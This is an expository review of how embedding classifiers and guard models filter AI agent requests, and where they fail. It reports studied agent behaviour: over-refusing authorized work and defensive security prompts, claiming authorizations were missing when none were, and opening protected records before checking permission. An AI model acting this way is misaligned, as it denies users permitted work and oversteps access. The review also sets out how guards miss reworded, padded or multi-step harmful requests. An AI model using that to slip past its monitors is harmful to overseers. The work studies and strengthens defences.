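A user who wants an agent to forward a client list could also call it the contact sheet, or the names of everyone the company does business with. A filter that searches for the words "client list" misses the other versions, and nobody can list them all in advance. An embedding classifier should handle rewording much more easily. Encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so one stored example can cover many wordings.

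Encoders are fairly good at recognizing the same meaning in different words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared eight encoders with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were and found an average correlation of 0.87. *MOLDCAST* (2026) reports a harder test, based on real Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and so reversed whether a sentence supported some claim. The test paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into German and back. Cosine similarity placed the paraphrase closer to the contradicting sentence than to its original in only 1.2% of 3,932 cases. However, the test kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalized word, the details the edits usually change.

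*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that what counts as similar depends entirely on an encoder's training. Most encoders learn to give much more weight to topic than to a word such as "not".

### When one word reverses the meaning

In an example from Cao, people rated the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly equivalent. One encoder, gte-base, gave them a similarity of 0.82, but gave the first headline and its negation 0.94. Eight of the nine encoders Cao tried on this example gave the negation a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same similarity.

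With these scores, a nearest-neighbor filter that weights its neighbors by 1/distance would misclassify the first headline if it had stored the paraphrase as harmless and the negation as harmful. The headline is 0.18 from the paraphrase and 0.06 from the negation, so their weights are 5.6 and 16.7, and the filter would give the headline a 75% score for "harmful".

The polar bear example is worse than average. Across Cao's pairs of close paraphrases, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation 77% of the time. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on several kinds of altered sentence. The altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did 29% of the time when it was a negation, 31% when a word was replaced with its opposite, and 21% when two parts of the sentence swapped roles.

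Swapping the roles in a request can change whether it is harmful. "Send the client's file to the auditor" and "send the auditor's file to the client" contain the same words, but only one of them might be a leak. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" as more similar to rewordings with the same meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") than to versions with the roles swapped ("the author saved the lawyer"). The hidden states of four language models showed the opposite pattern. These were older models trained only to predict words, so a newer model might do better, but the result suggests that filters that compare hidden states might miss a role swap.

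In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) explains why such errors are common. Writers usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully in new language. Frias measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The overlap was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

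Frias also audited a check in a working agent system. The check was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original, and it did so whenever their similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because all of them scored at least 0.83. One scored 0.96 even though it changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug. The scores were least useful for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, which are details that written policies depend on.

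To find out whether embeddings contain any information about reversals, Frias varied meaning and word overlap separately. An invented version for "Send the client list to the auditor" would look like this:

| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Email the client list to the auditor | Our accounts inspector needs the names of everyone we do business with |
| Opposite meaning | Do not send the client list to the auditor | Keep the names of everyone we do business with away from our accounts inspector |

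When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoder setups separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The setup in the audited system performed close to chance. With only ten sentence pairs of each type per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but the better encoders' embeddings evidently do reflect reversals. A filter with a single threshold can't easily use this information, because harmless rewording often moves the embedding further than a reversal does.

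Cao's remedy, which resembles the attention weights of an exemplar model, gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. On a harder test, where the encoder had to pick the correct paraphrase out of three sentences, only 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%, though that still leaves about a quarter of the answers wrong. Such repairs may also fail on new text. A correction that Frias fitted to one set of sentences scored 0.75 on a second set but only 0.53, close to guessing, on a third set from a separate writing session.

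### New wordings for an export-control filter

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, tested two embedding filters for a Japanese system that answers questions about export controls. The filters had to refuse off-topic questions, some dangerous and others merely irrelevant. One filter measured a question's similarity to the average embedding of 86 on-topic questions. The other was a support vector machine, which learned a boundary that left the widest possible gap between the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones.

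The researchers then put one to five random export-control terms in front of off-topic questions. This tests whether a change in vocabulary can hide what someone is asking, though it isn't paraphrasing, since the original question stays intact. The table shows the share of 336 off-topic questions that each filter refused.

| Encoder | Class average, 1 term / 5 terms | Support vector machine, 1 term / 5 terms |
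|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% / 100% | 98% / 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% / 58% | 96% / 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% / 29% | 97% / 70% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% / 20% | 89% / 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% / 9% | 98% / 68% |

On these questions, the class average was more robust than the support vector machine only with the first encoder, though Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the class average is the more robust method. With the other four encoders, the support vector machine refused more off-topic questions at both one term and five terms. The choice of encoder affected the results more than the choice between the two methods.

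Even the 100% result is hard to interpret, because the study, like HarmBench, doesn't measure false blocks. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that any added text pushes a question away from the tight cluster of on-topic examples. If so, the filter might also refuse a genuine export-control question that is long or full of technical terms.

The same problem affects their translation test. They translated 34 off-topic questions into English, and the filters, which had only Japanese examples, refused 79% to 100% of them. With an encoder built only for Japanese, both methods refused every question, possibly because the encoder represented all English text as unlike the Japanese examples. A test with on-topic questions in English would have shown whether the filters could identify the subject.

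### How much repeated phrasing is in the test sets?

A filter can also score well because the test repeats the same requests in nearly the same words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for near-duplicates in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful prompts. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to any other prompt in the set reached a threshold, and compared the results with equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of math problems.

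More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the math problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the math problems.

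Duplicates can inflate recall. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful test prompts are versions of one request, and a filter catches all 40 and half of the other 60. Its recall is 70%. If the 40 versions count as one request, the filter catches 31 of 61, or 51%. Duplicates could also lower recall if the filter missed the repeated request, but a request that appears 40 times is probably familiar, so the filter is more likely to catch it.

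Near-duplicates do more damage when they appear in both a filter's stored examples and its test set, because a nearest-neighbor classifier then only has to recognize a near copy. A high score on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that a filter can handle new wordings, while duplication on HarmBench's scale could explain only a small part of a high score. The duplication figures for these two benchmarks don't apply to WildGuardTest, ToxicChat or XSTest. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by keeping all versions of a request together, in either the stored examples or the test set, and by counting each group of versions once.

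### Do guard models change their verdicts?

Label-only guard models can be very sensitive to wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased a language model's answers and ran the paraphrases through six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, rating it unsafe. Both are refusals, so the word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

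When a guard confidently rated the original answer unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. For answers confidently rated safe, the figure was below 1% for all six guards. The high rates arise partly because Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer if any of its paraphrases changed the label. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, at least one would do so 40% of the time. The same small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have been milder than the original answers.

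The best evidence on agent guards comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They took 1,220 agent steps from AgentDojo and rewrote only the user's instruction, leaving the agent's actions and everything it had read unchanged. Six English versions included typos, synonyms, terse and polite phrasings, and a human paraphrase. To control for random variation, they also tested a version that changed only the spacing. Most of the 19 guards were general-purpose models given the same written instructions.

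For all but two guards, rewording a request changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than changing only its spacing. The exceptions were AgentDoG (1.8 points) and ShieldAgent (3.5 points), both built specifically to judge agents. Random variation was sometimes a bigger problem than rewording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing differed, and between 12.4% and 14.9% when the wording differed.

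Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate for attacks fell by 7.4 percentage points when the instruction was in Amharic. An operator whose users write in several languages can't rely on tests run only in English.

The user requests in AgentDojo are harmless, so the experiment shows that most guards tolerate rewording of a harmless request, but not whether they would recognize a harmful request in unfamiliar words.

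There is much less evidence about rewording the policy. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept each guard's instructions fixed, and there seems to be no published figure for how often verdicts change when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Two findings suggest that rewording would have some effect. In the *LPG* experiments, reordering the rules made DynaGuard less accurate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also cite earlier work in which changing only a prompt's formatting shifted a language model's accuracy by tens of points. An operator could measure the effect by writing the policy in several equivalent ways and running the same requests under each version.

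### What a stable verdict shows

A guard can give the same verdict for every wording of a request because it ignores the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, and its verdicts didn't change under any rewording or translation. When the researchers removed the user's request altogether, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The record of the agent's steps was enough to judge these cases, so the guard's stability doesn't show how well it understands requests.

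Training for consistency can be similarly misleading. Pinneri and Louizos first trained guards to give every paraphrase the average score of its group. The guards changed their labels less often but became less accurate, and the labels were steadier partly because the guards rated almost everything safe. A more cautious target, which usually leaned toward the less safe scores, reduced label changes and raised accuracy for five of the six guards.

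Judging paraphrases of a request the same way is therefore necessary for understanding what it means, but not sufficient. The verdict must also change when a small edit makes a harmless request harmful. A keyword list can catch such a change if the edit adds a listed word, but still give different verdicts on paraphrases of the same request.

A model has a better chance of passing both tests if it reads the two texts together. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used pairs of sentences that shared most of their words but were only sometimes paraphrases. Typical sentence encoders, which process each sentence separately, distinguished the paraphrases from the other pairs with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65. When language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters read both sentences in one input, a simple classifier trained on their hidden states reached 0.90 to 0.96.

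An embedding filter can't make this kind of comparison because it encodes its stored examples before the request arrives. A policy classifier can, because it reads the policy and the request together, but it may not do so. Some of the models Deng tested read both sentences together and still scored only 0.55 to 0.64, probably because their developers had trained them to judge whether a passage is relevant to a question, which depends much more on topic than on exact meaning.

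## The same topic with a different purpose or permission

Two requests can use the same words and still need opposite verdicts, because one has permission or a legitimate purpose and the other doesn't.

A filter can fail on such cases for two reasons. The deciding fact may be in the text but have too little influence on the similarity score. Better examples or training can fix this. Or the fact may be missing from the text, and then no classifier that reads only the text can recover it, however well it reasons.

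### When the text leaves out the deciding fact

Suppose an agent receives the instruction "Send the customer records to the auditor" 1,000 times, and in 300 cases the data owner has not approved the transfer. The approvals are in a database that the filter can't access. All 1,000 requests have the same embedding, and a policy classifier receives the same words each time. Allowing them all produces 300 errors and blocking them all produces 700, so the lowest possible error rate is 30%. A classifier that copies the label of one stored request would be wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is the Cover and Hart limit for this case.

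The operator might still prefer to block all these requests. If a leak does ten times as much harm as a wrongly blocked transfer, allowing everything causes 3,000 units of harm and blocking everything causes 700. But blocking everything doesn't separate the leaks from the legitimate transfers, and neither does guessing. A filter that blocks 40% of the requests at random blocks 40% of the leaks and 40% of the legitimate transfers.

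*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If two situations give a classifier identical input but require different verdicts, a deterministic classifier must get one of them wrong. A classifier that answers "authorized" with probability p is right with probability p in one situation and 1 − p in the other, so its average accuracy is one half. Xiao also built 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the retrieved text and the proposed reply were identical and only a separate policy differed. Giving the same answer every time was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while looking up the policy was right in all 128.

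In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) found the same limit with a trained classifier. Each pair of business tasks in their benchmark gives the agent the same request, such as paying an invoice, but the company's records permit it in only one of the two tasks. A classifier trained on the wording was right 50% of the time and never judged both members of a pair correctly.

Agents often lack this information in practice. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of four related open-source systems for running agents. None of them gave the language model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions.

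An operator can remove the limit by adding the missing fact to the filter's input. This is easier for permission than for purpose, because companies usually record who approved what. A user's private purpose often has no record, and asking about it gets only the user's claim. But the operator does know the agent's own purpose, and the benchmark in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses it to label similar behavior differently for different agents. For example, a request for help with Python code would be ordinary for a programming assistant but outside the role of a hospital's billing agent.

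### When the similarity measure underweights it

Stating a permission doesn't help if the filter's similarity measure ignores it. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a public filter meant to catch replies that pass a planted instruction on to other agents. It compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has read and flags the reply if they share too much wording. On one model's replies, DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 that spread the instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate ones. It flagged all 30 replies that fully reproduced a quotation or template as the user had asked. The user's request contained the permission to copy, but DonkeyRail scored only the overlap between the records and the reply.

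Hidden states contain much more information than shared wording, so a classifier that uses them might do better. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The harmless request in each pair asks for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis or moderation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every pair.

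Schwarz used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, with five open models. For each number in the hidden state, the probe takes the largest value across all the tokens of a request x. This produces a list of numbers, z(x), and the probe computes the score

s(x) = v · z(x)

where v is the direction from the average list of 100 harmless requests to the average list of 100 harmful ones. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Schwarz set each model's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests and then kept it fixed.

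The probes ranked requests almost perfectly on broad data, made up of new AdvBench requests and the safe prompts from XSTest. They did much worse on the 70 pairs that Schwarz had designated as the main test.

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs where the harmful request scores higher | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% |
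| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% |

A security team could hardly work with a filter that blocked so many legitimate requests. The problem did not show up on XSTest, even though its safe prompts contain alarming words. At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of those prompts.

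### Why a common threshold fails

In 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. The false-block rates can still be high because the filter applies one threshold to all requests. As an invented example, suppose the harmful request in a pair about malware scores 9 and its partner scores 8, while the harmful request in a pair about tax fraud scores 6 and its partner scores 5. The threshold must be below 6 to catch both harmful requests, so the filter also blocks the harmless malware request. Raising the threshold above 8 would allow both harmless requests but miss the tax fraud.

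The AUROC in this example is 0.75, because it also compares requests from different pairs, and the harmful tax request scores lower than the harmless malware request. Changing the topic changes the score by 3 points, while changing the requested action changes it by only 1. The filter could pick out the harmful request if it scored both members of a pair, but in use it scores one request at a time and can't subtract the effect of the topic.

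Schwarz's thresholds were also too low for these topics, since the harmless partners scored much higher than ordinary safe prompts. Better thresholds helped, but when Schwarz chose them on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake. At their own fixed thresholds, they blocked at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

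### How far the matched-pair result extends

Before the evaluation, Schwarz set criteria for calling a result an "Entanglement Wall". The AUROC had to fall by more than 0.10 and the error with new thresholds had to exceed 20%, both at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The harmful request also had to score higher more often than chance, and the original threshold had to cause a clear problem. Three of the five models met every criterion. The evidence was mixed for the two Qwen models, whose confidence intervals for error with new thresholds extended as low as 17%. All five models lost AUROC on each of the three other sets of pairs, by 0.17 to 0.34.

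Two classifiers that used only words or short strings of characters, not hidden states, also did worse on the 70 pairs, scoring 0.535 and 0.567 compared with 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data. Since a classifier can nearly solve the broad task using vocabulary alone, a high score there is weak evidence that it recognizes harmful actions.

The hidden states did contain the distinction. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs, using the three models chosen for this test, reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. The classifiers trained on broad data had put too much weight on the wrong features, as an exemplar model does when its attention weights are poor. But a word-count classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955 on the 70 pairs, so the wording often revealed which request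 was harmful. Real requests may offer fewer of these clues.

An operator may not need matched pairs for training. Schwarz also fitted two methods to a separate collection of labeled requests in 43 categories. Like the Mahalanobis distance, these methods account for how features vary. With thresholds set on that collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other sets, they blocked at most 14% of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. These methods also read the hidden states differently, so it isn't clear which change helped.

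The labels should also be read with some caution. No second person labeled the pairs. A language model that checked them agreed with 94% of the labels and usually agreed that the topics matched, but agreed that the two requests had the same form only 72% of the time.

Schwarz's main probe resembles a comparison with two class averages rather than a nearest-neighbor classifier, so its exact error rates don't apply to systems such as kNNGuard, but those systems can make errors for the same reason. If a filter's harmful examples are about malware and its harmless ones are about recipes, a malware analyst's request will lie closest to the harmful ones. Some systems pair harmful examples with harmless ones like the analyst's request, but this helps only if the encoder places the two far enough apart.

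### Legitimate work on sensitive topics

Schwarz's pairs are artificial, but models have also refused people doing real work on dangerous topics. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

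The three models refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 44% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34% of those about analyzing malware, but none about analyzing logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the students asked for. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the groups contain different prompts, which students wrote during the competition.

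The models refused more often when a prompt included a statement of permission, such as a mention of being on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be random variation, because the researchers rephrased prompts that the models had already refused.

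An agent can reasonably distrust a user's claim to have authorization. Suppose 100 attackers and 900 defenders ask about an exploit, and half of the attackers but only a tenth of the defenders say they have authorization. Then 50 of the 140 people who claim it are attackers, or 36%, compared with 6% of those who don't. Under these assumptions, the claim is a warning sign, even though most of the people making it are honest. An operator can avoid relying on the claim by having the agent check permission in a record that users can't edit.

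Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models relied on similarity to harmful content instead of reasoning about intent or authorization. A classifier given only a prompt's embedding predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.827, while one given only the alarming words and claims of permission reached 0.572. Refused prompts also lay close together, with 33% of their ten nearest neighbors also refused, compared with 12% for other prompts. These results are consistent with judging by similarity but don't establish that the models did so. An embedding also contains information about the requested action, and a model that reasoned about actions would often treat similar prompts alike.

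### Do harmless documents change the verdict?

A filter needs context to judge permission, but irrelevant context can cause it to misjudge a request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and the two gpt-oss models at low reasoning effort as filters. The study added Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests, as a system that looks up background material would. The passages were harmless, so the correct verdicts stayed the same.

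On average, the guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts on requests, with a range of 3% to 24%. In 72% of the changes, a correct verdict became wrong. When the guards judged a model's answers instead, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts. One added passage was enough to cause many of these changes, and randomly chosen passages also caused them.

On harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about 14% of the verdicts changed, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false block. In both tests, the added text apparently made the guards more likely to label requests safe. This reduces over-blocking, but it would also help an attacker who hid a harmful request in encyclopedia text.

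High reasoning effort helped gpt-oss-120b only slightly, reducing the share of verdicts it changed by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 points for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on requests.

Context that looks relevant can also mislead an agent. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested phone-operating agents with a pop-up in which a calendar app asked for access to the user's contacts, supposedly to share playlists. Agents accepted the same pop-up much more readily during a calendar task than during a music task, even though only the app's name, and not its stated reason, matched the calendar task.

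### Can classifiers use evidence of permission?

In Rips's experiment with pizzas and quarters, people's knowledge could overrule a resemblance. A classifier that reasons might also overrule one if it has the deciding fact. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on operations such as refunds and data transfers. Each operation appeared with four sets of evidence, two that permitted it and two that didn't. For example, a delegation might be active in one version and revoked in another.

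The test set had 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning classified all 160 correctly. Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories of harmful content and can't take a policy as input, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund request has no visibly harmful content, whether or not anyone has authorized the refund.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since Nemotron 3.5 allowed 58 of the forbidden operations with reasoning turned on. In a separate test with slightly different settings, Qwen3.5-27B made only seven or eight mistakes per run without reasoning. A capable model given the policy and the evidence can apparently judge most of these cases correctly without reasoning, and reasoning may remove the last few errors.

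Differences were larger on harder cases. Jing and colleagues collected 1,215 test requests from public examples for two access-control programs and used the programs' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of the requests. gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 84.2% and wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one case, it denied an employee access to an expense that she had submitted. The rules made submitters editors and editors viewers, so she had access, but the model didn't combine the two rules. A company that already keeps its permissions in such a program can use it to decide these cases exactly.

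A model may also detect a missing permission when asked for a verdict but ignore it when choosing an action. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 300 pairs of cases that differed in one fact, such as whether an authorization covered the proposed action. They measured how much more often a model blocked the unsafe version than the safe one. For example, a model that blocked 60% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones would have a difference of 55 percentage points.

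When the researchers asked for an explicit verdict, the difference was 53 to 73 points, depending on the model. When the models could choose their own next action, the difference in how often they took the proposed action was only 2 to 42 points. GLM-4.7-Flash flagged 59% of the unsafe actions when asked about them, yet chose 98% of them when acting. This is a good reason to use a separate filter that must give a verdict, even if the filter is the same model as the agent.

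Changing an explicit rule shifted the verdicts by 84 to 95 points, but changing authorization shifted them by only 38 to 69. Some of this insensitivity may come from flawed cases, since two human reviewers checked 120 pairs and both approved only 105 of them on every criterion.

### When the agent has to decide for itself

Siu and colleagues tested ten models as agents in a fictional consulting firm, without a separate filter. They used 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request, but they differed in either the user's permissions or who wrote the document containing the instruction. To pass, the agent had to act in the authorized case and refuse in the unauthorized one.

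Without information about permissions and authors, agents passed 5.8% of the pairs, which reflects random variation because both cases in a pair looked identical to them. With both kinds of information, they passed 49%. The improvement came almost entirely from unauthorized requests, which agents refused 86% of the time, up from 40%. Agents completed only 61% to 63% of authorized requests, whatever information they received.

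In 22% of a sample of 500 failures on authorized requests, the agent refused because it considered the material sensitive, for example as "HR data". These agents reacted to the topic even when the input included the permission. In another 12%, the agent claimed that an authorization was missing when nothing in the input indicated this. Automatically blocking every unauthorized action would raise the share of pairs passed to 63%, but it couldn't make an agent carry out an authorized request it had refused.

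The agents in Zhao and Lin's benchmark had to find the deciding record themselves, and sometimes they needed permission to open a file. The two best models of the eleven tested, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, handled both members of a pair correctly about 60% of the time, but they made very different mistakes. Astra refused or put off 32% of authorized requests, while Neon refused only 7%. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34% of the unauthorized cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to.

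Zhao and Lin used earlier model results to select hard tasks, so the 60% doesn't estimate performance on ordinary work. They also wrote a separate set of tasks and finalized it before running any model. On the 12 tasks in this set that restricted what the agent could read, four models passed between 31% and 86% of the pairs. Adding a short checklist raised this to between 97% and 100%. The checklist named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the conditions held. The models could apply the permission rules but often failed to check them before acting, so an operator's policy should name the records to check as well as the actions it forbids.

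## Harm that arises only from a combination of steps

When an agent copies customer records to a shared folder and later opens that folder to the public, each step looks ordinary, but together they leak the records. A filter that compares each step with stored examples could allow both.

Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether similarity can handle combinations at all.

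### The pet fish problem

In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet, like a dog, or a typical fish, like a cod. Most supporters of prototypes then relied on fuzzy-set theory, which gives each item a degree of membership in a category between 0 and 1. An item's membership in a combined category is the lower of its two values. If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.8 as a fish, it scores only 0.7 as a pet fish, which is less than its score as a fish.

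Smith and Osherson, in *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested this rule with 48 pictures and three groups of 20 people. One group rated how well each picture fit an adjective, another how well it fit a noun, and the third how well it fit the two combined. For odd combinations, such as a brown apple, the average ratings on a 10-point scale were 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination. The fuzzy-set rule predicts 3.54, the lower of the first two ratings. Multiplying or averaging those two doesn't give the observed rating either, and even the higher one is too low. Guppies are a poor example of this effect because people don't rate them as more typical of pet fish than of fish.

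In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) defended the stronger conclusion that concepts can't be prototypes or exemplars. They reasoned that people can understand endless new combinations of concepts, so the meaning of a combination must follow from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, and that prototypes and exemplars don't combine this way.

Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, replies that people don't combine concepts so strictly. In one of Hampton's experiments, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, they should have accepted only activities they had put in both categories, but they also accepted 25% of the games they had not considered sports and 54% of the sports they had not considered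 games. These deviations were systematic. Across several pairs of categories, people's ratings for the two parts explained 93% of the variation in their ratings for the combination.

Hampton attributes this to people pooling the features of both concepts. Suppose sports and games have three typical features each, and an activity needs two of the three to belong. The combination then has six features, and an activity needs four. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature qualifies, although it isn't a game.

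This kind of compensation would cause mistakes in a filter. A request with every typical feature of customer data but only one feature of disclosure to outsiders could be classified as a leak. A rule that requires both conditions would avoid this error.

Combinations also gain features that neither part has. People associate pet birds with living in cages and talking, which are typical of neither pets nor birds. *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* gives the similar example of pet fish living in tanks. Harm from a combination of steps is a feature of this kind. Public exposure of customer data is not typical of copying files or of opening folders to the public, so a filter can't detect it by combining the typical features of each step. The filter needs examples of the combination or information about what the steps do.

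### The same steps in a different order

An agent that backs up a database, checks the backup and then deletes the database has done a routine migration. If it takes the same three steps but deletes the database first, the data is lost. A filter that looks at each step separately receives the same information in both cases if the steps are worded identically.

Suppose a classifier scores the risk of each step separately, giving the backup 0.1, the check 0.1 and the deletion 0.7. The highest score is 0.7 and the average is 0.3, whatever the order of the steps. Averaging the steps' embeddings also loses the order, because (b + c + d)/3 equals (d + b + c)/3. No classifier that uses only the highest score and these averages can distinguish a backup, a check and then a deletion from a deletion followed by a backup and a check.

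An encoder that reads the whole sequence can do better. Modern encoders take account of word positions, so the same steps in a different order get a different embedding, and a classifier could learn which order is dangerous. This works only if the embeddings differ enough. Encoders often place a sentence with swapped roles as close to the original as they place a paraphrase, and sentence embeddings could not be used to determine whether an answer agreed with a passage. A nearest-neighbor filter would probably need stored examples of both orders and an encoder trained to separate them.

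A written rule can be much simpler, such as allowing a database to be deleted only after a successful check of its backup. The filter tracks one fact, which starts as "no checked backup". It allows the harmless sequence, where the check comes before the deletion, and blocks the harmful one, where the deletion comes first. The rule depends on this fact being accurate, so the filter must reset it if someone adds records after the check, because the backup is then out of date.

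In the harmful sequence, the data is gone after the first step, so a classifier that waits for the whole sequence can only detect the loss. To prevent the loss, the classifier must judge each action before the agent takes it, using the history so far, or read the agent's plan in advance.

### Judging the whole history

Most guardrails in production judge each tool call separately, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). One obstacle to judging calls together is that rereading the whole session before every step is slow and expensive. A typical session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeds 100,000 tokens.

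An alternative that takes less compute is to judge each step separately and flag the whole run if any step looks unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026) had to test the guard ShieldGemma this way because full histories didn't fit into its 8,192-token limit. This method can't detect harm when every step looks safe on its own, and its false alarms accumulate over a run. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, independently of one another, it will flag 33% of harmless runs with 20 steps.

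Other designers train guards on complete runs. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels each run as a whole because the safety of an action may depend on which files the agent read earlier or what it later sends over the network.

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested TACIT, a classifier that passes the full history of a run through an ordinary language model and applies a trained linear boundary to the model's hidden states. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs, on six agent benchmarks. TACIT scored 80.7, and a version that combined several layers scored 86.2. The best released guard, AgentDoG, scored 62.3.

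Most of this gain seems to come from training on data from the same benchmarks. The same language model, fully fine-tuned on that data, reached 84.2. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, TACIT's best average was 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. On TraceSafe, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, that version scored only 48.3.

They also examined where guards lose the relevant information. In each matched pair, the messages and the final tool call were identical, but one version left information out of the called tool's description, which made the call unsafe. The verdict scores of three guards ranked these pairs no better than chance. A simple comparison of the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of them correctly, so the hidden states contained information about the mismatch that the verdicts didn't reflect.

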